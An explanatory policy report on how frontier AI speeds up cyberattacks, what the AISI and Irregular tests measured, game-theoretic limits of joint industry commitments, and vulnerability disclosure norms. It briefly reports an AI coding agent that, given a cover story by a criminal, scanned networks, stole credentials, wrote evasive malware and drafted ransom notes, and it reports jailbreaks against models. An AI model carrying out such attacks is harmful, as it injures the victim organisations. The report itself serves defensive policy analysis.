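# Collective industry action on frontier AI cyber risk: what joint commitments by AI developers and cloud providers can and cannot achieve

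## How frontier AI changes cyberattacks, and which companies can act on it

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter, misuse or disable computer systems without their owner's permission. Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They now offer models that can do much of the work of a cyberattack. Many of these models run on cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, which rent out computing power and host software. Developers and cloud providers, many of them direct competitors, have begun to act jointly on the risk that AI makes attacks cheaper and more frequent. How much they can achieve depends on which steps of an attack the models speed up and who controls the defences against those steps.

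### How an attack runs, and how a defence runs

Attackers who break in through software first need a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that lets them do something the owner did not allow. They then need an exploit, which is working code or a procedure that uses the vulnerability, and a victim whose systems still contain the flaw. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security laboratory Irregular, describes tests in which an OpenAI model found a memory-handling error in a widely used open-source database. On its own, such an error may only crash a program, but the model wrote an exploit that let anyone who could reach the database server over the network run commands on it and read its data. The flaw was a zero-day, meaning that the maker did not yet know of it and no fix existed.

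Criminals with that exploit would still have to find organisations that run the database and leave it reachable from outside, and break in. They would then collect passwords and move from machine to machine towards accounts with more access, until they could copy the data or encrypt it for ransom.

Many break-ins require no new software flaw. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through one of four routes, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. Two of them, the exploitation of public-facing applications and of remote services, often depend on software flaws. Software fixes do little against the other two, which are phishing, where attackers trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files, and the misuse of valid accounts.

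Defending against a software flaw requires several parties to act. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, whoever finds the flaw tells the maker first and publishes later, on an agreed date or after a deadline. If several makers share the flaw, they may agree on an embargo, during which everyone who knows of it keeps it secret while the makers prepare fixes. The maker writes, tests and releases a patch, a change to the software that removes the flaw. Each operator, meaning an organisation that runs the software, must then install the patch to be protected.

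A patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. By May 2025, the time between disclosure and exploitation had already shrunk to days, according to an NCSC assessment reported by UKAuthority, and the NCSC thought it almost certain that AI would reduce it further. An operator that patches once a month is too slow to keep up. Old systems are even more exposed because many no longer receive patches. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports the NCSC's judgement that by 2028 attackers will likely use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in legacy technology at scale.

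### Where AI models save labour

Attackers have used AI at most of these steps. The NCSC's list, in ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*, includes reconnaissance of victims, vulnerability research, malware development and social engineering, which means deceiving people.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases, both investigated by Anthropic, that show how much human work AI can save in a cyberattack. In early 2025 a criminal with limited technical skill gave an AI coding agent a set of preferences and a cover story. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access points, entered corporate networks, gathered credentials, wrote malware that evaded detection, copied out sensitive data and drafted ransom notes demanding up to $500,000. The campaign hit 17 organisations in a month. By November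 2025 Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002, running an espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. That percentage is Anthropic's own estimate, based on its view of its own product, and outsiders cannot easily reproduce it. Still, the human role had shrunk from directing an operation throughout to little more than oversight.

NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of cyberattacks but unlikely to fundamentally change attackers' goals. Consistent with this, victims reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Part of the rise in reports may come from victims who have learned to recognise AI in an attack.

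Frontier AI also saves defenders labour in finding flaws, since they do the same work as attackers to find them. In a two-week trial, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, used several of them to look for weaknesses in a staging copy of its own research platform. AISI found and fixed several real weaknesses, including a cloud setting that let malicious actors impersonate other users. It could make repairs at once because it ran the platform itself. But when thousands of organisations use a product, finding its flaws faster mostly adds to the backlog of patches that somebody has to install.

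### What the tests measured

AISI's best-known test of a whole attack is "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attacker must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the first complete solution, in April 2026, by Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose release the company restricted so that defenders could use it first. The model finished 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. It started with access to the network, faced no live defenders or defensive tools, and was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore claimed only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems under those conditions.

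AISI tracks the speed of change with a different measure, the time horizon. It assigns each task in a set of narrow exercises the time a human expert would need, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated the horizon's doubling time at 8 months in November 2025, then revised it in February 2026 to 4.7 months, counted from late 2024. Those rates multiply the task length by about 2.8 and nearly 6 per year, respectively. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, and a newer version of Mythos Preview solved "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts.

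The 4.7-month figure is fairly robust to the choice of models, since leaving out any single earlier model moves it only between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It is weaker in other respects. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI timed real people on little more than a third of all the tasks. The newest models solve the longest tasks almost every time, so the test can no longer show where they would fail. AISI also caps the amount of text a model may process per task, which keeps results comparable over the years but understates what an attacker could achieve by paying for more. All the tasks are self-contained exercises, so the trend doesn't show how well the skill carries over to a defended network.

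On 22 June 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) warned business leaders in *The AI shift in cyber risk* that frontier models would transform both attack and defence within months rather than years. They urged businesses to patch faster, expose fewer systems, deal with unsupported technology, tighten access and rehearse for breaches, and admitted that none of this advice was new.

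AISI spent five months building a harder test, "Zero Energy", and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Two models released that year solved it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a company network with stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. The models started without any login and had to obtain the stored form of an administrator's password in the company's research division. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, GPT-6 Astra in every run it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

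Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports AISI's caveats, some of them important. AISI ran the models without their cyber safeguards. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security team to respond, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that guards stored credentials because the feature worked badly in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings let the models pass off their connections as internal, so they did not have to break into the outward-facing machines first. Peter Haigh, a senior technologist at the NCSC, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also thought the simulated network was possibly more secure than many real ones.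 The router mistake does not seem to make it less secure than those, since real networks are full of such mistakes.

Irregular's tests fill part of the gap because they use real products. Its FrontierCyber suite gives a model a goal against current software or hardware, with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered several zero-days, which Irregular says it is disclosing to the parties concerned. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest class, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. One impressive browser exploit worked with the browser's protective sandbox absent, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw. Irregular did this work with OpenAI, the model's maker. Irregular's and AISI's results both put GPT-6 Astra ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, but by very different margins. On Zero Energy,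 the newer model succeeded in every completed run and the older one in none, while on Irregular's challenges the share solved rose from about 15% to 38%. Neither set of tests measures how the models would perform against defenders who are watching for attacks.

### Who controls what

An AI developer decides what its model learns in training, including which requests to refuse, and who may use it. It can watch for misuse, ban accounts and withdraw a model. It can also offer trusted access, which gives the stronger cyber capabilities only to vetted defenders. OpenAI reports that in its own jailbreak tests (attempts to trick a model past its safeguards), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that it applies a stricter limit to accounts it assesses as higher risk. At a 91.5% refusal rate, a persistent attacker can still get some requests through.

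A developer cannot restrict access to open-weight models published by others, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The maker of such a model cannot monitor its use or recall it, and users can remove its refusals. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI cautions that open models may not match the latest jumps in capability as quickly. If they do, restricting access to a closed model gives defenders about half a year before open models catch up.

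Developers also set their own thresholds for when a model is dangerous. OpenAI reserves its "Critical" level for a model that can, among other things, develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help. Jackson and colleagues compare this with Amazon's threshold, which is met if a model would let a moderately skilled person discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. The same model could meet Amazon's threshold but not OpenAI's, so a joint promise to act on "critical" models would commit its signatories to act at different levels of capability.

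A cloud provider controls the computing power, the hosting and the customer accounts, and can cut off a customer who breaks its rules. Users often reach a developer's model through a cloud provider. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra for its own interface, Microsoft Azure and Amazon's Bedrock service, so someone who abuses the model may be a customer of Microsoft or Amazon rather than OpenAI.

Neither company can fix someone else's product. The software maker has to write the patch and the operator has to install it, whether that operator is a bank with a large security staff or a town council with none. The NCSC now wants operators to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days" and to take offline whatever they cannot patch or monitor, Infosecurity Magazine reports. Governments write few patches, but they can impose duties on everyone else. The UK's planned Cyber Security and Resilience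 Bill would extend its rules to data centres and managed IT providers, require serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours and raise the penalties for failing to report them, according to ITPro.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft each occupy several of these positions. All three develop frontier models, rent out cloud computing and write software that other organisations depend on, such as Microsoft's Windows and Google's Android and Chrome browser. They are also large operators, and can patch the services they manage themselves without waiting for customers. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable reach into other people's systems. When Microsoft signs a joint text on cyber risk, readers therefore cannot tell from the signature alone whether it has promised something as a developer, as a host or as the maker of Windows.

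### Joint statements and commitments

A joint statement is a text that several organisations sign, and it may contain no promises. In the Five Eyes warning, for example, the agencies tell companies to patch faster but set no deadline and take on no obligations themselves. A commitment is a promise by a named party to do a stated thing, and its strength depends on whether others can check it. If a software maker promises to patch every reported zero-day within 30 days and to publish the dates of report and release, the commitment is strong because anyone can use the dates to check whether it met the deadline. A promise to "prioritise security" is weak because nobody could show that the maker had broken it. Many joint texts contain both kinds of sentence, and four questions help to separate them.

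1. Who had to act? If the weak point is installation and the signatories are all AI developers, the people who matter have not signed.
2. What exactly did they promise? An answer needs a named party and an action, and preferably a date or a number.
3. Could outsiders check it? Some promises leave public traces, such as a dated patch. Others, such as a promise to share information in confidence, leave hardly any.
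4. What measurably changed? Signatures and meetings do not count here. Shorter times to a patch do, or more installed fixes or fewer successful attacks, and even then something other than the promise may have caused the change.

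## Why competing companies act together on security, and when they fail to

Companies that compete for customers often depend on the same software, and a flaw in it exposes all of them. They would all gain if somebody repaired it, but they may not share the cost. Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that members of a large group who each pursue their own interest will not pay for a benefit that all of them share, even if they unanimously agree that it is worth having. He allowed two main exceptions, when somebody forces them to pay and when those who pay get something extra that the others do not.

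### Free riding on a shared repair

A repaired open-source library is close to what economists call a public good. One firm's use takes nothing away from the others, and whoever paid for the repair cannot easily keep the rest from using it. A firm can therefore free ride, enjoying the benefit while leaving the cost to others. If every firm tries this, nobody makes the repair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* treats that outcome as a form of the same problem, even though no one gets a free ride.

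Suppose five firms share a software library and each can pay for one unit of repair, say a few months of an engineer's time. A unit costs the payer 10 and is worth 4 to each of the five firms. If only one firm pays, it loses 6 (4 − 10), although the group gains 10 (5 × 4 − 10). If all five pay, each gains 10 (5 × 4 − 10). But a firm that stops paying while the other four continue gains 16 (4 × 4).

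| Number of other firms that pay | Firm's gain if it pays | Firm's gain if it does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 10 | 16 |

A firm is better off by 6 if it does not pay, whatever the others do. If five firms all reason this way, none of them pays and each ends up with nothing, although each would have had 10 if all had paid. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

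A joint commitment can be worthwhile without including every competitor. If three of the five companies agreed to pay, each would gain 2, while the other two would each gain 12 without paying. But the agreement has to be binding, because any of the three could raise its gain from 2 to 8 by dropping out.

A critic suggested to Olson that a group could collect pledges and cancel the project unless all or nearly all members signed. Olson replied that a member has no reason to sign unless its own signature decides whether the project goes ahead. If the rules require every signature, each member can hold out for a bribe, and the deal will probably collapse.

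Small groups are more likely to succeed. If one of the five firms valued a unit of repair at 12, that firm would pay for the unit alone and the other four would benefit for free. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged", and observed that in small groups the small members tend to exploit the large ones. In an "intermediate" group, no member would pay alone, but each notices whether the others contribute, so the group may or may not act together. In a "latent" group, the members are so numerous that nobody notices one more or one fewer contributor, and voluntary provision fails.

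Frontier AI developers and large cloud providers are few enough that each can notice what the others do in public. The thousands of organisations that run the same database are a latent group, too large for members to notice whether any one of them does its part. An agreement among developers is therefore easier to reach than one among the organisations running the software, even though those organisations have to install the patches.

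Some firms have little reason to pay for even their own share of security. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security*, argue that systems are especially likely to fail when the people who guard them don't suffer from the failure. American banks generally had to refund a disputed card payment unless they could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could usually insist that their cash machines were secure and that the customer was mistaken or lying. Yet the British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud, apparently because their staff knew that nobody would take complaints seriously and became careless.

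AI developers are partly in the same position as the British banks. When a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm.

### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

In the library example, the firms' contributions add up, but some defences depend on the worst or the best single contribution instead. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies these three cases, which the economist Jack Hirshleifer analysed in 1983, to computer systems.

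In the total-effort case, security depends on the sum of what everyone does. Searching a large program for flaws roughly fits this case, because each extra tester may find something the others missed. In the weakest-link case, security depends on whoever does least. An embargo on an unpatched flaw ends as soon as one of the companies that know about the flaw reveals it. In the best-shot case, only the greatest single effort counts. Once one team has written a good patch, everyone can use it, and a second-best patch adds nothing.

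Varian gives each party an effort *x*, which costs *c* per unit, and a value *v*, which the party receives if the system holds. For two parties, the expected payoff of party 1 is

*P*(*F*(*x*₁, *x*₂)) *v*₁ − *c*₁*x*₁

where *F* is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of the two efforts and *P* is the resulting probability that the system holds. Under total effort, party 1 keeps adding effort until *v*₁*P*′(*x*₁ + *x*₂) = *c*₁. At that point, a little more effort raises the chance of success by just enough to pay for itself. But party 1 counts only its own value, *v*₁, whereas the two together would count *v*₁ + *v*₂, so it stops too early. Varian's result is extreme: the party with the highest ratio of value to cost does all the work and the other does none. The same holds for best shot.

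When security depends on the weakest link, no party can free-ride on a more careful partner, because the partner's extra care achieves nothing. Each party matches the other's effort, up to the level it would choose for itself. Many levels of effort are therefore stable, from none to the level that suits the party with the lowest ratio of value to cost. Which one the parties reach depends on what they expect of each other.

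Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested these predictions on people and found, as predicted, the least free riding in weakest-link games and the most in best-shot games. However, their participants moved in turn, which makes cooperation in weakest-link games easier than it is for companies that decide in private. Varian shows that a first mover who knows that the second will match its effort chooses the best of the stable outcomes.

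The number of participants also matters when their costs differ. Adding signatories makes a system more reliable if it depends on total effort, as a joint search for flaws does, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody with low costs. If the system depends on its weakest link, as an embargo does, adding signatories makes it less reliable because the group is more likely to include somebody reluctant.

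Penalties also have to fit the type of defence. For total effort, Varian recommends fining the party that can prevent failure at the lowest cost, with the fine equal to the losses the others suffer. For weakest link, he recommends a standard of due care, with damages owed only by parties that fall below it. With such a standard, each party also knows what to expect of the rest. A joint statement that specifies a level of care, such as patching within a fixed number of days, can create that expectation without a court, but it cannot make anyone pay damages.

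Varian also adds an attacker to the model. If defence is cheaper than attack relative to what each side stands to gain, the attacker gives up and the defender spends just enough to deter it. If attack is cheaper, the defender has to spend up to its limit. AI lowers costs on both sides, so we can't tell from the model who benefits. But in the model, a fairly small change in relative costs could force companies that now get by on moderate spending to spend far more.

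### When holding back depends on the rivals

The decision to withhold a risky model resembles the weakest-link case. Suppose withholding is worth 8 to a developer if all the others withhold too, because its customers stay safer and it loses no ground to a rival. Withholding is worth 0 if any rival releases, since attackers then have what they need and the developer has lost its sales for nothing. Releasing is worth 5 whatever the others do. In this assurance game, every developer would like all of them to withhold, but each wants to withhold only if it is confident enough that the others will. All withholding and all releasing are both stable outcomes.

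If there is one rival, and it withholds with probability *p*, withholding is worth 8*p* on average, which is at least 5 when *p* is at least 62.5%. With four rivals that decide independently, 8*p*⁴ must be at least 5, so each rival must be about 89% likely to withhold. If a developer thinks each of its four rivals is 80% likely to withhold, the chance that all four do is only 41%. Withholding is then worth about 3.3, so the developer releases. If all five developers think this way, they all release, although each would have preferred that all five withhold.

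Assuming that rivals decide independently can overstate the difficulty. If the same alarming test result would persuade either all four rivals or none of them, the developer needs only 62.5% confidence that it will persuade them.

A public statement can help in an assurance game because it changes what the firms believe about one another. If it raises each developer's confidence in each rival from 80% to 90%, the chance that all four withhold rises to about 66%. Withholding is then worth 5.2, which makes it the better choice. The same statement would not help fund the shared library, because a firm does better by not paying even if it is certain that everyone else will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar distinction between coordination problems, in which people lack information, and collective action problems, in which their interests conflict.

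A statement also cannot bind firms that did not sign it. If all four rivals are certain to withhold, but a sixth developer that signed nothing has a 50% chance of releasing, withholding is worth 4, so even the signatories release. Makers of open-weight models could easily be in the sixth developer's position, and their best models are only months behind closed ones.

The outcome in this example depends on the payoffs. If a developer could earn 9 by releasing while everyone else held back, it would release regardless of what it expected the others to do. Recent models of AI competition differ in the kind of game they describe.

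*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety measures advance at a fixed, slower speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of those measures, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is intermediate, racing and mutual restraint are both stable, as in the assurance game. When it is high, racing is no longer stable. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm can then build a lead before its rival responds.

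The firms in this model care only about their own profits, and a cyberattack on someone else rarely threatens to put an AI developer out of business. Cyber risk alone may therefore fall in the range where both firms race, unless liability, regulation or lost customers make developers bear more of the damage.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of how language models and people play AI development games, uses payoffs that are even less favourable to safety. In each round, a company that develops unsafely earns 2.4 against a safe rival and 2.0 against an unsafe one, while a safe company earns 1.0 and 0.6 respectively. In any single round, then, a company earns more by developing unsafely, even if its rival promises to be safe. The penalty for unsafe development comes later, through a risk that builds up with each unsafe choice.

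*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) applies a similar argument to the accord on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026. In its model, the accord does not slow the race, because each lab still chooses what share of its resources to devote to research. The risk of catastrophe is 75.0% when labs compete, compared with 4.1% if they were all held to a common research share. Requiring every lab to devote 25% to safety still leaves the risk at 53.6%. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and concern catastrophe in general rather than cyberattacks. The reasoning also applies to cyber risk, because a company can fully keep a promise about controls and still have a strong incentive to race.

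### Cheap talk and costly signals

A joint statement is easy to sign. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, studied "cheap talk", communication that is free to send, binds nobody and cannot be verified. Sceptics think such talk is worthless because a developer that intends to release a risky model would like a reputation for caution as much as one that intends to withhold it. Both will therefore sign, and rivals will learn nothing from either signature.

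*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) shows when a claim can be believed without proof, using the example of an employer who has a demanding job and an undemanding job to offer and does not know how able an applicant is. If able applicants prefer the demanding job and less able ones prefer the undemanding job, applicants have no reason to lie, and the employer can believe them. But if everybody wants the demanding job because it pays better, every applicant will claim to be able, and the employer learns nothing from the claim. An able applicant would then need a costly signal, meaning an action that a less able person would find too expensive to imitate.

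An AI developer might send such a signal by letting outside evaluators test each model before release and publish what they find. This would do little harm to a company that intends to hold back dangerous models, but a great deal to one that doesn't.

In the assurance game described above, talk alone should be enough. A developer that plans to release earns 5 whatever its rivals do, so it gains nothing by misleading them. *Communication in coordination games*, which Russell Cooper and colleagues published in 1992, supports this with experiments on pairs of players. In games where one option was less risky but another was better for both if both chose it, messages in both directions always led to the better outcome, while messages from only one player did not always do so. A joint statement resembles two-way communication because every signatory makes the same announcement. But the experiments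 involved only two players at a time, and each developer has more than one rival.

Economists disagree about how closely interests must align before a statement deserves belief. According to *Language and Coordination Games* (Lo, 2007), Farrell thought a statement was credible if the speaker would want to keep its word once the listener believed it, while Aumann thought the speaker must also want to be believed only when the statement is true.

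Suppose that releasing in the example yielded 7 instead of 5 when all the others withhold, because the developer then has the market to itself. Everybody still does best, at 8, if all withhold. But a developer that plans to release now also wants its rivals to hold back, and would sign a statement to encourage them. The rivals therefore learn nothing from its signature by Aumann's test, though they can still believe it by Farrell's, because a developer that expects the others to withhold prefers 8 to 7. The change also raises the confidence that a developer needs in a single rival from 62.5% to about 83%. Companies usually gain when a competitor stays out of the market, so Aumann's doubt applies to most joint promises to hold back a product.

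Farrell and Rabin explain that when interests align only in part, talk can still be informative but has to be imprecise. For example, a job applicant who would exaggerate a little if the employer believed her exact words can still credibly place herself in a broad category. Perhaps some joint statements are vague because rivals would not believe more precise claims from each other. Companies may also prefer vague promises because they are harder to break.

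### Other reasons to sign

Companies may also sign for reasons that have little to do with the shared danger. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that safety can be profitable if customers demand it or if companies fear costly regulation. It also warns that fierce competition can outweigh both incentives.

Customers cannot easily tell secure software from insecure software, so they may take a company's signature on a joint commitment as evidence of quality, which improves its reputation. This works only as long as careless companies don't sign, and they have no reason to hold back if signing requires nothing of them. A joint commitment can also forestall regulation if it persuades legislators that the industry is already dealing with the problem. Anderson and Moore report that organisations set up certification services for software and websites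 partly to avoid more expensive government rules.

A joint statement can also shift duties from its signatories to others. Anderson and Moore observed that software vendors had so far succeeded in "dumping" most software risks, and signatories who urge operators to patch faster may be doing the same. The advice may still be right, but it is more convincing when the signatories also take on a duty themselves, such as supporting old products for longer.

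Cooperation can last longer when companies have self-interested reasons to take part. Olson proposed reducing free riding by giving contributors a private benefit, such as the cheaper insurance a union offers its members. Sharing threat intelligence only with contributing companies could do the same, within the limits antitrust law sets on cooperation between rivals. According to Anderson and Moore, the security protocols SSH and IPsec spread because each firm that adopted them benefited immediately, without waiting for others. Reputation is a weaker incentive because it depends on outsiders noticing whether a company has kept its word.

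### Would exchanging plans close the "coordination gap"?

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, applies collective action theory to AI developers' safety policies. These policies concentrate on preventing harm, through tests and limits on release, and pay little attention to how companies and governments would act together if prevention failed. Mengesha thinks the neglect is structural. Preparation benefits almost everyone, but the burden falls on those who must slow down or keep spare capacity ready, so companies do too little of it.

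As a remedy, Mengesha proposes that developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and public agencies exchange if-then plans. Each would state what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. A public authority would keep the plans in a Scenario Response Registry and look for gaps. For example, a cloud provider might declare that it would suspend an account within an hour of a developer's warning about an attack. The developer could then plan its own response around that deadline.

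The proposal is convincing for companies that already want to act but do not know what the others will do. It is less convincing as a cure for the underinvestment Mengesha describes, which is a free-rider problem, because a company can file an excellent plan and still not pay for the spare capacity. Mengesha accepts that such arrangements may not fully solve it, but argues that they can still be better than no coordination.

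The full version of the registry would change payoffs by having each company post a bond, which it would forfeit if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. In the assurance example, a developer that released would lose a bond of 4, which would cut its payoff to 1. For withholding to be the better choice, each of the four rivals would then need to be only 59% likely to withhold, instead of 89%. In the library example, any penalty above 6 would make paying the better choice.

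But Mengesha also describes a minimum version without bonds, which has a set of scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises. Companies could set this version up soonest, though it would consist largely of dated statements that they could go back on without penalty. The dates would help outsiders compare plans with actions, except that Mengesha would allow the authority to share the response plans only with the parties involved.

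The evidence for the registry is indirect and comes mostly from nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and other fields with standing arrangements for emergencies. Mengesha also cites climate experiments in which cooperation collapsed when players were uncertain about the threshold for catastrophe, and attributes the collapse to doubts about what other players would do. Shared plans could reduce those doubts, but they would not establish where the danger begins, and AI developers do not even agree with one another on thresholds.

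Mengesha also claims that an imperfect arrangement now is better than a perfect one later. This is plausible if a failed arrangement does no harm. But Mengesha warns that companies may file plans they lack the capacity or intention to carry out, and that these plans may create false confidence. A hospital that relied on help that never came could be worse off than one that had prepared to cope alone.

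An if-then plan can also make restraint less likely. Mengesha cites a 2025 proposal in which Anthropic noted that a developer's required safeguards can be lowered if another developer passes a capability threshold without those safeguards. This is the matching behaviour in Varian's weakest-link case. A company with such a plan protects itself from being the only one to hold back, but it also tells its rivals that one careless release could lead everyone else to lower their safeguards.

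## Vulnerability disclosure: how reporting deadlines became an industry norm

The software industry has worked under an if-then plan for a quarter of a century. If a software maker has not fixed a reported flaw by a certain date, whoever found the flaw publishes it. The rule came from a few organisations that set deadlines for their own reports, not from a contract or law. The companies that received the reports complained, won some changes and mostly met the deadlines.

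### From secrecy to 45 days

In November 1988, graduate student Robert Morris released a program that copied itself across the early internet and overloaded thousands of machines. Administrators had no common place to report the attack or look for a remedy. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, soon funded one, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* traces the center's work on vulnerability reports to 1988.

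At first CERT/CC usually waited for a fix before it published a flaw. Software companies could therefore take their time, and some researchers lost patience. During the 1990s these researchers turned to "full disclosure" and posted everything they knew about a flaw, sometimes with a working exploit, on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq. They argued that attackers often knew of the flaws already and that companies fixed only the flaws that embarrassed them. The companies replied that such posts armed people who could never have found the flaws themselves. Much of the dispute depended on how often attackers already knew of a flaw, which nobody could measure.

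In October 2000, CERT/CC announced a compromise to Bugtraq's readers. It would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed (CERT/CC, 2000). It could publish sooner or later in special circumstances, such as when attackers were already using the flaw. It continued to withhold exploit code, Government Technology reported at the time. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day deadline, although the center negotiates other dates when it sees a need.

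Microsoft, Oracle and several security firms also tried to write rules, forming the Organization for Internet Safety in 2002. Under its guidelines, published in 2003, 30 days was the starting point for agreeing on a date for the fix, and finders were to hold back technical details for another 30 days after it. Finders remained free to ignore the guidelines, and critics objected that vendors were writing rules for the people who criticized them.

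International standards came a decade later. ISO/IEC 29147 describes how a company should receive reports from outsiders and publish advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers how it should investigate and fix the flaws internally. Neither sets a deadline in days, which people had been arguing about. In July 2026, five government agencies from the US, the UK, the Netherlands and Japan published joint guidance on disclosure programmes, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy. From 2027, EU law will require makers of connected products to have a disclosure policy, according to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*.

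### Project Zero's 90 days

Google set up Project Zero in 2014 to look for zero-day vulnerabilities in widely used products, including those of its competitors. For more than a decade before that, its researchers had let vendors choose when vulnerabilities were made public. Google Project Zero (2019) found the results unimpressive because many fixes took over six months and some never came. Project Zero gave vendors 90 days, twice as long as CERT/CC allowed, and then published the details.

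Google's Project Zero published details of bugs once its deadline passed, even when the vendors were Apple and Microsoft, which caused a dispute. In February 2015 the team added a grace period for any vendor that tells it a fix is scheduled for a specific date within 14 days after the deadline, as MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reported. In one earlier case, a vendor's monthly patch day had fallen two days after the deadline.

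Project Zero later changed how long it waits after a fix before publishing a flaw's details. In 2020 it began waiting the full 90 days by default, even if the vendor fixed the flaw sooner (ITPro, *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*). In 2021 it began giving users 30 days to install a patch before the details come out (Paganini, 2021, *Google Project Zero updates vulnerability disclosure policy moving to a “90+30” model*). Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a patch on day 47 leads to publication on day 77. If there is no patch by day 90 and none due within the grace period, the team publishes at once. A flaw that attackers are already using gets seven days instead of 90.

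Since July 2025 the team has also been testing what it calls reporting transparency. Within about a week of reporting a vulnerability, it publicly names the maker, the product and the deadline, but gives no technical details. Willis (2025), writing for the team, explained that a supplier may fix a component such as a chip driver long before other companies build the fix into their products.

A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) objected that Google profits when Project Zero lowers confidence in competitors' products, and thought the team would stay credible only if it held Google to the same standard. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* now lets anyone check whether it does. On 3 November 2026, it listed six flaws from that year whose deadline had passed without a fix. Five were in Google's own Android and Pixel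 products, and two of those had been open for 231 days. Project Zero evidently discloses Google's missed deadlines, but it cannot prevent them.

### One flaw from report to publication

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a file-compression library on 1 March. She sends the library's maintainers a technical description with a deadline of 30 May. They try to reproduce the problem and decide whether it is a vulnerability or a bug that no attacker could use. If they do not answer, she can warn them and publish, or ask CERT/CC to reach them, as CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* explains. CERT/CC sometimes declines valid reports because the flaw is minor or its staff have no time.

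Once the maintainers have confirmed the flaw, they write a patch, test it and look for the same mistake elsewhere in their code. They also obtain a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a number everyone can use to refer to the flaw. On 17 April they release the patched version with an advisory, a notice in which they list the affected versions and tell users to update. NIST, the US standards institute, then adds the CVE record to its National Vulnerability Database, which many companies rely on to learn what they need to patch. On 17 May the researcher publishes the technical details.

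The month before publication is meant for installing the patch, but it is often too short. Products that contain the library need their own updates, and the organisations that run those products have to test the updates. The database can also be a bottleneck. In August 2026, NIST asked for public comments on how to rebuild it, according to that month's *Policy Pulse* (2026).

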